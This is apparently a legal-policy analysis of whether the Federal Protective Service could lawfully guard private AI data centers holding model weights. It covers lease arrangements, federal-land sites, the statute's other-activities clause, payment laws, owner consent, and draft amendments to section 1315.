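However, an agency can treat its rented suite as a facility with its own perimeter, so DHS would have to explain why a strong door and a guard outside the hall were not enough. The agency's small share of the campus also weakens DHS's case, because officers controlling the gate would have to stop everyone bound for the other 96 percent to protect one hall. A court might accept officers inspecting trucks at the gate during a specific bomb threat, but it would probably not accept them running the gate for the developer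 year after year.

The agency could try to solve this by also renting the gatehouse and the entrance road, much as the Portland lease includes parking. The government would then occupy the entrance, and everyone who drove in would cross federal property. GSA would have to show that the agency needed the gatehouse for its own work, and the developer would have to let a federal tenant control who reached its buildings. Few companies would agree to that unless the threat was severe.

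### Renting the whole campus

If the agency rented all 500,000 square feet and the land inside the fence, FPS could protect everything there. If the developer's employees stayed and ran the machines for the agency, the government would occupy the campus through its contractor, and the buildings would also fit Part 139's definition of a federal facility. Officers could stand guard outside the hall that holds the model weights because that hall would be federal property.

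Leasing would still leave gaps, because the weights might belong to the developer. An officer at the door could arrest a thief in the act, but if the developer discovered a week later that someone had copied the weights, the case would normally go to the FBI. Exit searches for drives would need a legal basis outside Part 139.

The federal security standards might not apply either. CISA's *Interagency Security Committee Policies, Standards, Best Practices, Guidance Documents, and White Papers* applies them to buildings that federal employees occupy for nonmilitary activities. A campus staffed only by contractors may not meet that description, in which case the agency would have to write equivalent requirements into its own contract.

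Money is the larger obstacle. A lease of this size would need committee approval unless the rent were below about $8 per square foot. Even at Portland's opening rent, it would cost nearly $20 million a year, and a working AI data center would cost many times that. The Interagency Security Committee notes that under federal budget rules, the government must commit the entire rent at the start when the payments over a lease's life exceed the building's value. A 20-year lease of a multibillion-dollar campus could therefore require almost as much money up front as buying it.

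The parties might try to avoid the cost by having the developer rent the campus back from the government and continue its commercial business there. The government would then hold a lease but have no staff, servers or work of its own on the site. That arrangement would be hard to call occupation, and even harder to call a lease for the accommodation of a federal agency.

### A lease meant only to bring in police

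A much cheaper plan would be for an agency to rent one small office on the campus. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 102-73.140* lets agencies arrange their own leases of up to one year when the space is free or costs $1 a year. The developer could offer a room on those terms, the agency could occupy it, and DHS could post officers outside. The lease would not require a prospectus or a feasibility study. Leasing a larger space could be harder. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *When may agencies that do not possess independent leasing authority lease space?*, an agency that uses its delegated power to lease 2,500 square feet or more of special purpose space first needs GSA to find that no vacant federal space is suitable.

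The most obvious objection to the one-dollar office is that the agency has no use for it, so the lease would accommodate the developer rather than the agency. GSA may lease space only to accommodate an agency, and the same limit presumably applies when GSA delegates its leasing power.

A court could also reject an agency's stated reason for a lease. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court set aside the plan to add a citizenship question to the census because the department's stated reason seemed contrived. If an agency said it needed a desk at a data center for outreach, but its emails discussed only police protection, a judge could set aside the lease on the same ground.

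The third objection would remain even if the lease were valid. Leasing a 100-square-foot office would make only those 100 square feet federal property. Protection of the rest of the facility would depend on what is necessary to protect that office. The easiest way to protect an office that sits needlessly inside a target is to move it, and DHS would have created the need for protection itself by renting the room.

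The best reply is to give the office real work. Federal inspectors might need to test new models on the developer's own hardware, or check that the developer was following security conditions in a government contract. They could do that only on the campus, which would explain both the lease and the lack of competing offers. The census decision also supports this reply. The Court said that judges should not reject an agency's stated reason merely because the agency also had unstated ones, so an agency that truly needed the office could also want the police protection that came with it.

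This reply answers the first two objections but does little about the third. Commercial nuclear plants are a useful comparison. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at them, and its rules (10 CFR 50.70) require the owners to provide rent-free office space. These are real federal offices doing important work inside some of the best-protected private sites in the country. But the plants' own armed guards protect the sites, under security rules that the commission sets. The government has not treated the inspectors' offices as a reason for federal police to take over perimeter security.

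### Private data centers on federal land

A developer that builds on federal land is better placed to get protection. By early 2026 the Energy Department had invited proposals for data centers at four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The Army had offered land at Fort Hood, Fort Bragg, Fort Bliss and Dugway Proving Ground, according to *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (Doran, Morton and colleagues, 2026). The Army's leases let a company finance, build and run a data center for up to 50 years, more than twice as long as GSA may rent a building.

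The land remains federal property, but the building on it would probably be private. Under ordinary property law, a landowner also owns any building on the land unless the parties agree otherwise, as they often do in long ground leases. The Army requires developers to restore the land at the end of the term, which suggests that it expects them to own the building.

Even so, FPS would have a much stronger case for protecting the people on the site than it would on a private campus. Section 1315 protects "persons on the property", and an engineer in a private building on federal land, or a guard at the fence, is on federal property in the ordinary sense. An armed attack anywhere on the site would threaten people the statute covers, so officers would not have to ask whether the attackers might be heading for an agency's hall.

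The model weights and servers would remain the company's property. FPS could protect them indirectly by guarding the site, but section 1315 would not make their theft an offense against federal property. The government could narrow this gap by negotiating a lease under which it keeps title to the building as well as the ground and rents the building to the developer. Developers would probably resist, because they use their buildings as security for loans.

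DHS can have the power to protect a data center on Energy Department land without having a standing duty to do so. The transfers clause helps to explain why. GSA was not responsible for guarding the national forests, Army bases or nuclear laboratories, so it had no such duty to pass on to DHS. This reading therefore need not imply that DHS must guard the ski resorts that private companies run on national forest land.

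### Who guards the federal sites now

The Energy Department relies largely on contractor guards, who have powers that FPS's contract guards lack. Under the Atomic Energy Act (42 U.S.C. 2201(k)), the department can authorize contractors' employees to carry firearms and make arrests without a warrant. They may arrest only someone who is in the area of the offense or fleeing directly from it. They may enforce only the Act and laws about federal property in the custody of the department or its contractors.

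A guard at Oak Ridge could arrest a person who broke into a government laboratory or stole the Department of Energy's equipment, but not someone stealing a private company's model weights, because the weights are not federal property. The private building might also stand well away from the most heavily guarded part of the site. Unless the lease provided otherwise, the developer would probably hire its own guards for the building, as it would anywhere else.

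On Army land, the Secretary of Defense has a duty much like the one in section 1315 to protect property under the department's control and the people on it (10 U.S.C. 2672). Military police and civilian officers control the gates, and entering a base for an unlawful purpose is a federal crime (18 U.S.C. 1382). A data center inside the gates would have all of this protection without FPS, while one on a separate parcel outside them would have much less protection.

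Federal criminal law can also cover more conduct on a military base. Some military land is under exclusive or concurrent federal jurisdiction, where ordinary theft and the destruction of private property are federal crimes (18 U.S.C. 661 and 1363). Smashing a company's server there could lead to federal charges. The developer would need to check which jurisdiction applies to its parcel, because it can vary within a single installation.

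### Asking for FPS officers under subsection (d)

Under subsection (d), the Secretary of Homeland Security may send FPS officers to protect property that the government owns or occupies, and the people on it, if the head of the agency with "charge or control" of the property requests them. The Energy Secretary could request officers for Oak Ridge, and the Secretary of Defense could do so for Fort Bliss.

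An agency that leases land to a developer for 50 years probably keeps enough "charge or control" of it to satisfy the statute, though a developer might worry that it doesn't. Under the Army's leases, the Army can inspect the site, the developer must follow federal rules, and the land eventually returns to the Army. Because the statute uses the word "or", an agency that remains responsible for the land should qualify even if the tenant runs it from day to day. The agency could remove most of the doubt by reserving in the lease a right to provide security.

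The Secretary of Homeland Security may then extend the rules in Part 139 to the site, or DHS and the requesting agency may agree in writing to use that agency's authority and regulations. At an Energy Department site, the department's existing trespass rules might be more useful than rules designed for office buildings. But FPS officers who used the Energy Department's arrest powers instead of their own would also be subject to the limits in the Atomic Energy Act.

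The best reason for the Energy Secretary to request FPS officers is their power of arrest. An FPS officer protecting people at Oak Ridge would be on official duty and could arrest someone for any federal felony on reasonable grounds, including the theft of trade secrets from the private building. The Energy Department's contractor guards do not have that authority. The officers would still have to be assigned to protect federal property and the people on it, so the Secretary could not request them only to guard the company's servers.

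Subsection (d) has limits that a lease cannot change. Only an agency head can make the request, and the Secretary of Homeland Security may refuse it. The subsection covers designated officers and does not mention contract guards, though FPS usually relies on those guards to staff a door around the clock. An agency could also use the subsection for a hall it rents on a private campus, but the officers would be there to protect that hall, and their presence would not make the developer's other halls federal property.

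## Protection by executive designation, without a lease

A developer with no federal tenant and no federal land would need the Secretary of Homeland Security to send FPS officers simply because its site matters to the country. The likeliest basis for this is the other-activities clause, and the argument for using it is short:

1. The Secretary may prescribe "other activities for the promotion of homeland security" for FPS officers to carry out.
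2. Protecting a compute facility promotes homeland security.
3. The Secretary may therefore assign FPS officers to protect one.

The argument probably fails because the clause covers what officers may do while on duty, not where DHS may assign them.

### Does guarding a data center promote homeland security?

This premise is easy to accept. The Homeland Security Act lists preventing terrorist attacks and reducing the country's vulnerability to terrorism among DHS's main tasks (6 U.S.C. 111). A truck bomb at a large data center would be a terrorist attack by most definitions. A foreign government's theft of model weights would not be, but courts rarely second-guess the executive about what threatens national security, so a judge would probably accept the premise in that case too.

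But nearly every business would pass the same test. Guarding a hospital, a chlorine plant or a bank's payment center also promotes homeland security. If the clause had no other limit, the Secretary could post federal police almost anywhere, so a court would look for a narrower reading.

### What the clause adds to an officer's job

Like the other powers in (b)(2), this one is available only to officers on official duty, which normally means protecting federal property. The clause lets an officer who is already doing that job take on extra tasks. An officer at a Social Security office might help the city police evacuate the block after a bomb threat, or pass on a report about a suspicious truck near a power station. Neither task is strictly necessary to protect the office, so the clause still has some effect under this reading.

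Treating any post the Secretary orders as an official duty would undo much of the rest of the section, although a supporter of the broad reading would argue for it, as with "secured" property. Under (b)(2)(E), officers may investigate only offenses against federal property or people on it. If the Secretary could prescribe anything as an "other activity", he could have officers investigate burglaries at private warehouses. The Energy Secretary has to request FPS officers under subsection (d), so it would be odd if DHS could send them to a private company without any such step.

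Courts also tend to read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the earlier items. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a fish was not a "tangible object" under a law against destroying records. This rule is of limited help to opponents of the broad reading because it restricts the type of activity, while the dispute here is about the place. The earlier items in section 1315 include carrying firearms and making arrests, and standing armed at a gate is much the same kind of work. The Court has also refused to narrow a similar phrase, "any other law enforcement officer", in *Ali v. Federal Bureau of Prisons* (2008).

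The section's purpose is a better guide. Its heading refers to "public property", and nearly all of its text concerns federal buildings. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Court said that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes", meaning that it does not make fundamental changes to a regulatory scheme through vague or minor provisions. A power to police private industry would be a major power to place in the last item of a list of police powers. If DHS tried to guard the whole AI industry this way, a judge might also demand clear authorization from Congress under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). That objection would be weaker if DHS guarded only one site.

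The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Law Enforcement and the Portland Protests* (2020) also supports the narrow reading. It quoted the other-activities clause and still concluded that officers may work outside federal property only if their work is connected to protecting that property or to an offense against it. It described an appellate ruling that upheld the arrest of a woman four or five blocks from a federal building, after officers followed her from a disturbance she had caused inside. The court relied on the continuing threat to the building, not on a general power to promote homeland security.

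### DHS's own reading

DHS seems to have read the clause narrowly. According to the Brennan Center, FPS policy suggests that the department's general counsel requires the "other activities" to relate to protecting federal property. This account of the legal opinion is secondhand, and the Brennan Center says the opinion does not appear to be binding. A new general counsel could presumably withdraw it. But even the expansive October 2025 memo, as quoted by The Handbasket, requires a connection to protecting federal property.

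FPS policy is less strict about task forces. The Brennan Center found that it allows officers to join terrorism task forces and others with no connection to federal property. Anyone arguing for a post at a data center would cite this as an example of FPS officers doing homeland security work away from federal buildings. It is not a close match, though, because the FBI runs the terrorism task forces and has its own authority to investigate terrorism. An FPS officer at a company's gate would have no partner agency with a legal duty to guard the site.

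Officials can also interpret a broad clause more expansively under political pressure. The DHS intelligence office has a similar power to address unspecified "other threats to homeland security", and in 2020 it decided that this power allowed its staff to collect intelligence on Americans protesting against Confederate monuments. The Brennan Center wants Congress to delete the FPS clause and to make DHS report every year on anything it does under that clause.

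The word "prescribe" suggests that a Secretary would need to issue a definite instruction to use the clause. A phone call from an FPS regional director would not be enough. After the 2020 dispute over unnamed officers, a careful lawyer would want a signed order that named the site, the task and the officers.

The order could not cover contract guards, because the clause applies only to officers designated under (b)(1). This is a serious practical limit, because staffing one post day and night takes about five people, counting shifts and leave. The 497 inspectors in Cantu's declaration could therefore staff only about a hundred posts nationwide, even if they did nothing else.

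### Deployments away from ordinary federal buildings

According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Had Authority to Deploy Federal Law Enforcement Officers* (2021), the department had used section 1315 five times since 2015 to designate officers from its other agencies. All five designations were to protect federal property and the people on it.

The 2015 deployment to Baltimore came closest to the data center case. According to the Brennan Center, there were concerns about an attack on a private energy provider. However, FPS sent 400 officers on the theory that unrest might harm federal facilities. FPS also told the DHS Office of Inspector General that it had cross-designated officers for border wall construction, which was a federal project. In Portland in 2020, DHS deployed 755 officers at various times over three months, at an estimated cost of $12.3 million. The inspector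 general found that section 1315 authorized the deployment because the officers were there to help protect federal facilities.

FPS's role at major events is harder to explain, because a stadium or convention center may have no federal tenant. FPS has a Rapid Protection Force that trains for special events, terrorist threats and natural disasters. The clearest statute on event security, 18 U.S.C. 3056(e), authorizes the Secret Service to help plan and carry out security at events that the President considers nationally significant, but it does not mention FPS. The ordinary reading of section 1315 covers FPS officers who protect federal staff, command posts and nearby federal buildings during an event. Officers who search fans at the stadium gate need some other authority, most likely the other-activities clause.

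That kind of event work would be the best precedent for using the clause at a data center, but a limited one, because an event lasts only a few days. A court that accepted FPS officers at a championship game could still reject an indefinite post at a private company.

### Disasters

After a disaster, federal officers can instead work under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law. *Taking Confusion Out of Crisis* (Yesnik, 2013) explains that the process normally starts when a state governor asks for help because the state's own resources are not enough. The President then declares an emergency or major disaster, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) pays other federal agencies for their work. The state usually pays part of the bill, up to a quarter. The President can act without a governor's request only where the federal government has primary responsibility, as Bill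 Clinton did after the 1995 bombing of the federal building in Oklahoma City.

The Stafford Act may offer the closest thing in current law to a federal guard at a private compute facility. It covers services essential to "protecting and preserving property", a phrase not limited to public property. Suppose a bomb damages a private data center that runs a region's hospital records, and the local police are overwhelmed. At the governor's request, FEMA could perhaps pay FPS to secure the site, but it would have to find that this served the public and not only the company.

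The Stafford Act would not give the officers much power. Yesnik, citing a 2012 Justice Department opinion, noted that it includes no authority to make arrests. The state might have to deputize the officers before they could enforce its laws. They would also leave when the emergency ended, because the federal government provides only what the situation requires, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deployable Federal Assets Supporting Domestic Disaster Response Operations*. A governor cannot use the act to guard an undamaged data center against a possible future attack.

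The guards FPS hired after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 stayed much longer. FEMA asked FPS to protect its disaster response centers, medical teams and field offices in Louisiana. FPS hired Blackwater, a private military company, at $950 per guard per day and paid it $33.3 million through December, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory Report on Armed Guard Services Provided by Blackwater Security Consulting* (2006). FPS officials said they usually used contract guards for fixed posts at FEMA sites so that their officers could stay mobile and answer calls.

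FEMA expected to need guards at some sites for two to five years. In July 2013, nearly eight years after the storm, it committed another $426,575.52 for FPS to provide round-the-clock security for federal operations in Louisiana, according to FEMA's *Daily Mission Assignment Activity* (2013).

Katrina shows that FPS can run armed posts for years at sites other than ordinary office buildings. But FEMA requested and paid for the guards, who protected its own operations. CBS News described the contract as covering 164 armed guards for FEMA reconstruction projects. FPS did not hire them to protect Louisiana's refineries or banks.

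### No procedure for designating a place

Section 1315 lets the Secretary designate officers but has no equivalent provision for places, so there is no designation list, application process or eligibility standard for data centers.

Congress has written such procedures elsewhere. Under the DHS counter-drone law (6 U.S.C. 124n), the Secretary or the Attorney General identifies the facilities to protect by assessing their risk, and each must be connected to certain federal missions. An older law (46 U.S.C. 70051) lets the President order measures to protect ports and waterfront facilities, many of them private, from sabotage when he finds that national security is in danger. Since Congress knows how to let the executive choose private sites to protect, a court would hesitate to find that power in a section that doesn't mention it.

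The 2002 Act lets the Secretary delegate authority for protecting "specific buildings" to another federal agency if he decides that a building's protection requires it. This passage, which the U.S. Code prints in a note below section 1315, is not the missing procedure for designating buildings. The Secretary could use it to transfer protection of a courthouse or a laboratory to an agency better able to guard it.

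The passage lets the Secretary transfer responsibility for a building that DHS already has to protect, but it does not add buildings to DHS's duty. The Secretary could not use it to give the Energy Department authority over a private data center, because he has no such authority himself. He also could not delegate protection to the developer, because a company is not a federal agency.

### What a critical infrastructure label does

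Federal law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would seriously harm the country's security, economy, or public health or safety (42 U.S.C. 5195c). A large data center could easily qualify. A 2024 presidential memorandum grouped critical infrastructure into sixteen sectors, including information technology and communications, and assigned a federal agency to work with the owners in each sector.

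The label mostly brings advice, information and some duties. CISA, the DHS agency that works with these owners, can assess a site's weaknesses if the owner agrees. A company can give the government sensitive details about its security, and federal law protects those details from public disclosure (6 U.S.C. 673). A 2022 law directs CISA to write rules requiring some owners to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours.

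None of this turns a private building into federal property or gives an FPS officer a duty there. The designation covers much of the private economy, including power companies, hospitals, banks and food producers. If it were enough to bring in FPS, the agency would have far more sites to guard than it has officers. Making data centers a separate sector would change which officials their owners deal with, but it would not change who guards the buildings.

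Congress has sometimes protected infrastructure through criminal law instead. Seriously damaging an energy facility is a federal crime no matter who owns it (18 U.S.C. 1366), and that might cover an attack on a data center's substation. The FBI can investigate such an attack without anyone designating the site. Most owners rely on private guards to protect their sites and on federal agents to investigate after a crime.

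### Who would pay

FPS depends on fees from the agencies it protects, many of which have no choice of supplier. In January 2016, FPS told the Internal Revenue Service that the agency had to obtain guards for GSA-owned and leased buildings through FPS, according to the IRS's *Security Guard and Explosive Detector Dog Services and Programs* (2020).

A developer could probably afford FPS's services. At Blackwater's 2005 price, 164 guards would cost about $57 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of a large AI data center. It would be harder to find a law that lets FPS take the company's money and spend it on guards for the company.

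By default, FPS can't keep money that a private developer sends it. Under the Miscellaneous Receipts Act (31 U.S.C. 3302), an official who receives money for the government must deposit it in the Treasury unless another law provides otherwise. If a developer sent FPS a check for $10 million, the money would go to the Treasury and FPS would have no more to spend on guards. Other laws make partial exceptions or separately allow charges.

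| Law | Who may pay | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 U.S.C. 586(c) | Those to whom an agency furnishes "space and services" | Back to the account that bore the cost, with any excess going to the Treasury |
| Economy Act (31 U.S.C. 1535) | Another federal agency | To the agency that does the work |
| General user-fee law (31 U.S.C. 9701) | Anyone who receives a service from an agency | Normally to the Treasury |
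| DHS gift rule (6 U.S.C. 453) | A donor, if an appropriations act permits the gift in advance | Wherever that appropriations act allows |

Section 586(c) is the developer's best candidate for a law that would let FPS charge it for guards, because the section lets an agency recover its costs and does not expressly limit the charge to federal customers. The developer could argue that guarding is a "service" and that FPS may bill it like any other customer. But the law defines "space and services" to include quarters, maintenance and repair, which a government landlord provides to an occupant. FPS would be guarding a building that the developer already owns, and a court could well decide that the section does not cover this.

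The Economy Act might help if a federal agency wanted the site guarded. Suppose the Defense Department depended on a developer's models and offered to pay FPS to protect the data center. The department would need an appropriation that covered the expense. It would also have to decide that a private company could not provide the service as conveniently or cheaply, which would be hard to show when security firms already guard most data centers. The Act lets one agency pay another but gives neither new police powers, so FPS would still need authority to guard the site.

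Calling the payment a gift would not work much better. DHS can accept gifts of property or services only if an appropriations act permits it in advance, and that permission may come with conditions. A payment in return for guards at the donor's gate is also hard to describe as a gift.

FPS's spending is also limited. Congress has usually made FPS's fee revenue available for protecting federally owned and leased buildings and for FPS's operations. DHS could argue that "operations" includes anything FPS may lawfully do. Under that reading, the revenue might be available if the other-activities clause authorized the post, but FPS could not spend it on a post that no law authorized. Congress has passed express reimbursement laws for some other federal services, which suggests that agencies generally need such a law.

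### If the owner agrees

The company's consent would let officers onto its land, though the company could limit that consent to the parking lot and the gate, or withdraw it. As with the data center next door to a federal office, consent would not give FPS the authority that section 1315 does not provide, or let it keep the company's payment.

It would also bind only the company. An engineer's backpack belongs to the engineer, and a cloud customer may have its own locked cage inside the data center. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so it normally does not apply when a private guard searches the backpack under company policy. It does apply when an FPS officer conducts the search, and probably also when a contract guard does so under FPS's direction. The company could ask employees to agree to exit searches as a condition of entry, and a court might well uphold searches that are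 carefully conducted. Still, bringing in federal guards could make it legally harder to catch someone leaving with model weights.

Some developers might also worry about what the officers would see. An officer who is lawfully inside a building may generally seize evidence of a crime in plain view, including evidence against the company.

It is less clear whether outsiders could challenge an arrangement that the company wanted. A state might object that federal officers had taken over its job of policing private property, but it could lack standing to seek an injunction. When Oregon sued over federal detentions at the 2020 protests, a judge dismissed the claims on that ground because the state had not shown the kind of likely future injury that lets a court act.

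### If the owner refuses

A company that did not want federal guards would have standing to sue, because officers would be on its land. It would also have a strong case.

An executive order could direct the Secretary to use his existing powers, but it could not expand his authority under section 1315. A June 2020 order, for example, directed three departments, including DHS, to provide personnel to help protect federal monuments and property, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". A President could issue the same kind of order for data centers, subject to the same limit.

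In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's order to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Truman had argued that a strike would endanger the troops, but no statute authorized the seizure. Posting guards at a data center is a smaller intrusion, since the company would still run its business, but it raises much the same legal problem. A President's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, and a judge could read the property limits in section 1315 as a sign that Congress did not want federal police guarding private sites.

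The government's best answer would be *In re Neagle*, in which the Court held that the executive could assign a marshal to protect a Supreme Court justice even though no statute expressly provided for it. The decision supports some inherent power to protect, but the marshal was protecting a federal judge who was traveling to do his job, and the government has an obvious interest in keeping its own officials alive. Protecting a company's servers because they are useful to the country would require a much broader rule.

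The government would probably also owe the owner compensation under the Fifth Amendment, though paying it would not make an unauthorized order lawful. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by requiring farms to admit union organizers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. Guards who stayed all year would occupy more of the owner's land, and for longer.

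Officers could still enter without the owner's permission to stop an attack in progress, but that emergency exception would not let them set up a permanent checkpoint afterwards.

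## How Congress would have to amend section 1315

Congress could bring private compute facilities under FPS protection with a short bill. A full amendment would add private facilities to each of the six clauses that describe the covered property in section 1315 of the U.S. Code's *Public Buildings, Property, and Works* title. Congress would also have to make harder decisions about who picks the sites, whether an owner can refuse, who pays, and whether guards get any new powers.

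### Defining a covered private facility

The bill would need a new term, such as "covered private facility". It could mean "a privately owned data center, used in or affecting interstate commerce, that the Secretary designates in writing because an attack on it or a theft from it would seriously harm national security".

A new term is safer than stretching "federal property" to fit, which would bring the company's own servers under rules written for government belongings.

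Congress defined "data center" in a 2007 energy law (42 U.S.C. 17112), but that definition is broad enough to cover a bank's server room, so the criteria for designating a site have to be narrower. A threshold based on chips or megawatts would be easier to apply, but it would soon go out of date and could miss a small building that holds a copy of valuable model weights. A test based on harm would avoid both problems but give the Secretary more discretion. Congress could limit that discretion by capping the number of sites, ending each designation after two years and requiring the Secretary to explain each one to Congress.

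The Secretary should probably have to sign each designation personally, after consulting the Attorney General and the Energy Secretary. The list of designated facilities could not stay secret for long, because subsection (c) requires DHS to post its rules of conduct at each protected property.

### Why changing the duty is not enough

The simplest bill would only add private data centers to subsection (a). DHS would then have a duty to protect them, but under (b)(1) the Secretary could still designate officers only to protect property that the government owns or occupies. DHS would argue that the new duty made a post at the data center official. A person arrested there would reply that Congress had just amended the section without changing (b)(1). This would repeat the dispute over "secured" property, but the defendant would have a stronger argument.

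Nor could DHS issue rules of conduct at the data center or investigate a theft there afterwards.

If Congress added private facilities to the existing sentence in subsection (a), a court might decide that the transfers clause at the start of that sentence left the new duty with no effect. Putting the duty in a separate sentence avoids this problem.

| Clause | Sample wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
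| (a) | New sentence: "The Secretary shall also protect each covered private facility and the persons on it." | Creates a duty that does not depend on the 2002 transfers |
| (b)(1) | After "Federal Government", add "or a covered private facility" | Makes guarding the site an official duty, so officers can carry arms and make arrests there |
| (b)(2)(E) | Add "or against a covered private facility or information stored there" | Lets FPS investigate a theft of model weights after the event |
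| (c)(1) | Add "or a covered private facility", and "The regulations may not restrict the owner's ordinary use of its property." | Allows rules for visitors without making the company ask DHS before it moves a server |
| (d) | New paragraph: "On the owner's written request, the Secretary may detail designated officers to a covered private facility." | Lets a company ask for officers, which only an agency head can do now |
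| (e) | After "Federal Government", add "or of a covered private facility" | Lets states give officers power to enforce state law for the site's protection |

The change to (b)(1) would also let officers work in the streets around the data center as far as necessary to protect it, because the same sentence gives them their off-property authority. The same arguments about fences and sidewalks would arise there. Congress could add that officers may leave a covered private facility only to stop an attack on it or to pursue a suspect.

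The change to (b)(2)(E) is the easiest to leave out. The FBI already investigates trade secret theft and foreign spying, and a second federal investigator might get in its way. Without the change, FPS officers could still arrest a thief and would then hand the case to the FBI.

Congress would not need to reword the arrest power, but that power covers only federal offenses. Burning or bombing a data center is usually already a federal crime under 18 U.S.C. 844(i), which protects property used in interstate commerce from fire and explosives, but smashing a company's servers with a crowbar usually is not. Congress could create an offense like the one that protects energy facilities, or rely on agreements with states under subsection (e).

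Congress could leave subsection (f) as it is, though DHS and the Attorney General would have to write new guidelines for private sites. Subsection (g), which lists things the section does not do, would be a good place to say that a designation "does not make a facility federal property or displace state or local law". The developer would still have to comply with local noise limits and pay local taxes.

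### Consent and payment

Congress should normally require consent before FPS stations officers at a private facility. A bill could provide that "the Secretary may not station officers at a covered private facility without the written consent of its owner and operator". It should name both because one company often owns the building while another runs the servers. An owner should also be able to withdraw consent, perhaps with 60 days' notice so that FPS can reassign its officers.

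Besides the existing exception for an attack in progress, Congress might want one that lasts up to 30 days after the President finds that an attack is imminent. Under that exception, the government should pay for the guards and compensate the owner for the use of its land.

A developer that depends on federal contracts or export licenses could find it hard to refuse FPS protection, even if the statute required its consent. To keep that consent voluntary, Congress could forbid agencies to make FPS protection a condition of contracts or licenses.

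The Federal Protective Service would need separate authority to charge the owner, to keep the money and to spend it at a private site. A bill could say, "The owner shall pay the full cost in advance. The Secretary shall credit the payment to the account that bears the cost, and it shall remain available for that purpose until spent." The cost should include training, overtime and a replacement for each officer taken from a federal building.

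Congress has allowed this kind of payment in customs law. Under 6 U.S.C. 301, Customs and Border Protection can agree to provide extra inspection services to a company or airport that requests them, charge a fee and credit the money to the account that paid for the work. An older law, 19 U.S.C. 58b, requires certain small airports to have customs service at the users' expense. DHS also runs a reimbursable airport screening program, which the House voted to extend on 13 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Garbarino, Evans applaud House passage of their homeland security bills* (2026).

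These laws are good precedents for letting companies pay for federal officers' services, but weaker precedents for the work FPS would do. Customs officers inspect cargo because the public needs the inspections, and the fees pay for more or faster ones. An FPS officer at a data center would be guarding the paying company's property.

### Laws that empower guards or protect private sites

Adding private sites to section 1315 would not arm or deputize contract guards, because subsection (b)(1) would still allow the Secretary to designate only DHS employees. To give guards those powers, Congress would have to add a separate provision.

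Four existing laws offer wording that a drafter might copy.

| Law | Who gets the powers | What they must be protecting | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, 42 U.S.C. 2201(k) | Guards employed by federal contractors | Property under US jurisdiction at facilities "owned by or contracted to the United States" | Yes, at or in direct flight from the scene |
| NASA statutes, 51 U.S.C. 20133 and 20134 | Guards employed by NASA contractors | Federal property at facilities owned by or contracted to the government | Yes |
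| Section 161A of the Atomic Energy Act, 42 U.S.C. 2201a | Guards of private nuclear licensees | A facility the Nuclear Regulatory Commission designates, or private property it finds significant | No |
| Defense Department law, 10 U.S.C. 2672 | The department's own military and civilian personnel | Property under its "jurisdiction, custody, or control" | Yes |

A private building used by an AI developer with federal customers could qualify as a place "contracted to the United States." But the text in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* also requires the guards to be protecting property under the jurisdiction of the United States, and the company's own belongings do not qualify.

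NASA's law works in much the same way. The U.S. Code lets NASA arm contractors' guards who protect federally owned property. A separate provision of the Code, on arrests, is a little wider and also covers property that the government leases or controls. The Code of Federal Regulations requires NASA's guards to finish an accredited course and receive written certification before making arrests.

Copying these laws word for word would therefore help guards protect an agency's servers in a rented hall, but not the developer's model weights next door. Copying only the words about the facility could instead cover every data center with a federal cloud contract, however minor, and leave out a developer that had none.

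Section 161A is the closest match because it lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorize private guards protecting private property to carry weapons that state law prohibits, including machine guns. The section requires training and a fingerprint-based background check, and has no provision on arrests. A version for AI could let the Secretary authorize a developer's own guards to carry specified weapons at a covered private facility.

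Nuclear plants need a federal license, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can already inspect their security and penalize failures. An AI version of section 161A would have to create that oversight, perhaps by making inspections a condition of each designation. It could also be slow to take effect. Congress passed section 161A in August 2005, but the guidelines that brought it into force did not take effect until September 2009.

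The Defense Department's law in the U.S. Code, *Protection of buildings, grounds, property, and persons*, is the best model for drafting. It uses the same phrase to describe the property in its provisions on the duty to protect, investigations, regulations and agreements with states, so there is no inconsistent word like "secured" to dispute. The law has no other-activities clause. It lets the Secretary of Defense designate personnel by name, position, installation or category, which would have avoided most of the 2020 dispute over FPS's unnamed officers. For each category, the Secretary must specify the powers and find that they are necessary and that training is available.

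The same law requires the Secretary to consult local police before sending civilian officers outside the department's property. It also lets the department reimburse local police for their help. Section 1315 allows DHS to use local police with their consent but does not mention paying them. For a remote data center, a bill that let the owner's money pay for extra sheriff's deputies might help more than one that sent federal officers from another state.

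### What Congress considered in 2026

No known 2026 bill would add private data centers to section 1315. The closest is the *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (2026), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced on 22 April. It would amend the counter-drone law to let DHS, in consultation with the Energy Secretary, designate private high-risk sites. Once DHS had trained and certified them, the owner's guards could then act against a drone that posed a credible threat. Representative Matt Van Epps introduced the House companion on 9 June.

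The bill includes several provisions that an FPS amendment would need: designation by the Secretary, certified private guards and an end date (30 September 2031). It would also protect owners and guards from lawsuits and prosecution, except for gross negligence or willful misconduct. But it authorizes $250 million in grants to help owners buy and run the equipment, rather than charging them.

The bill's list of sites that DHS must include covers nuclear plants and key parts of the power grid, but not data centers. Cotton said large AI data centers could qualify, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *New Republican Legislation Could Be Arming BlackRock-Owned Data Centers*. The bill would not give anyone power to arrest the person flying the drone.

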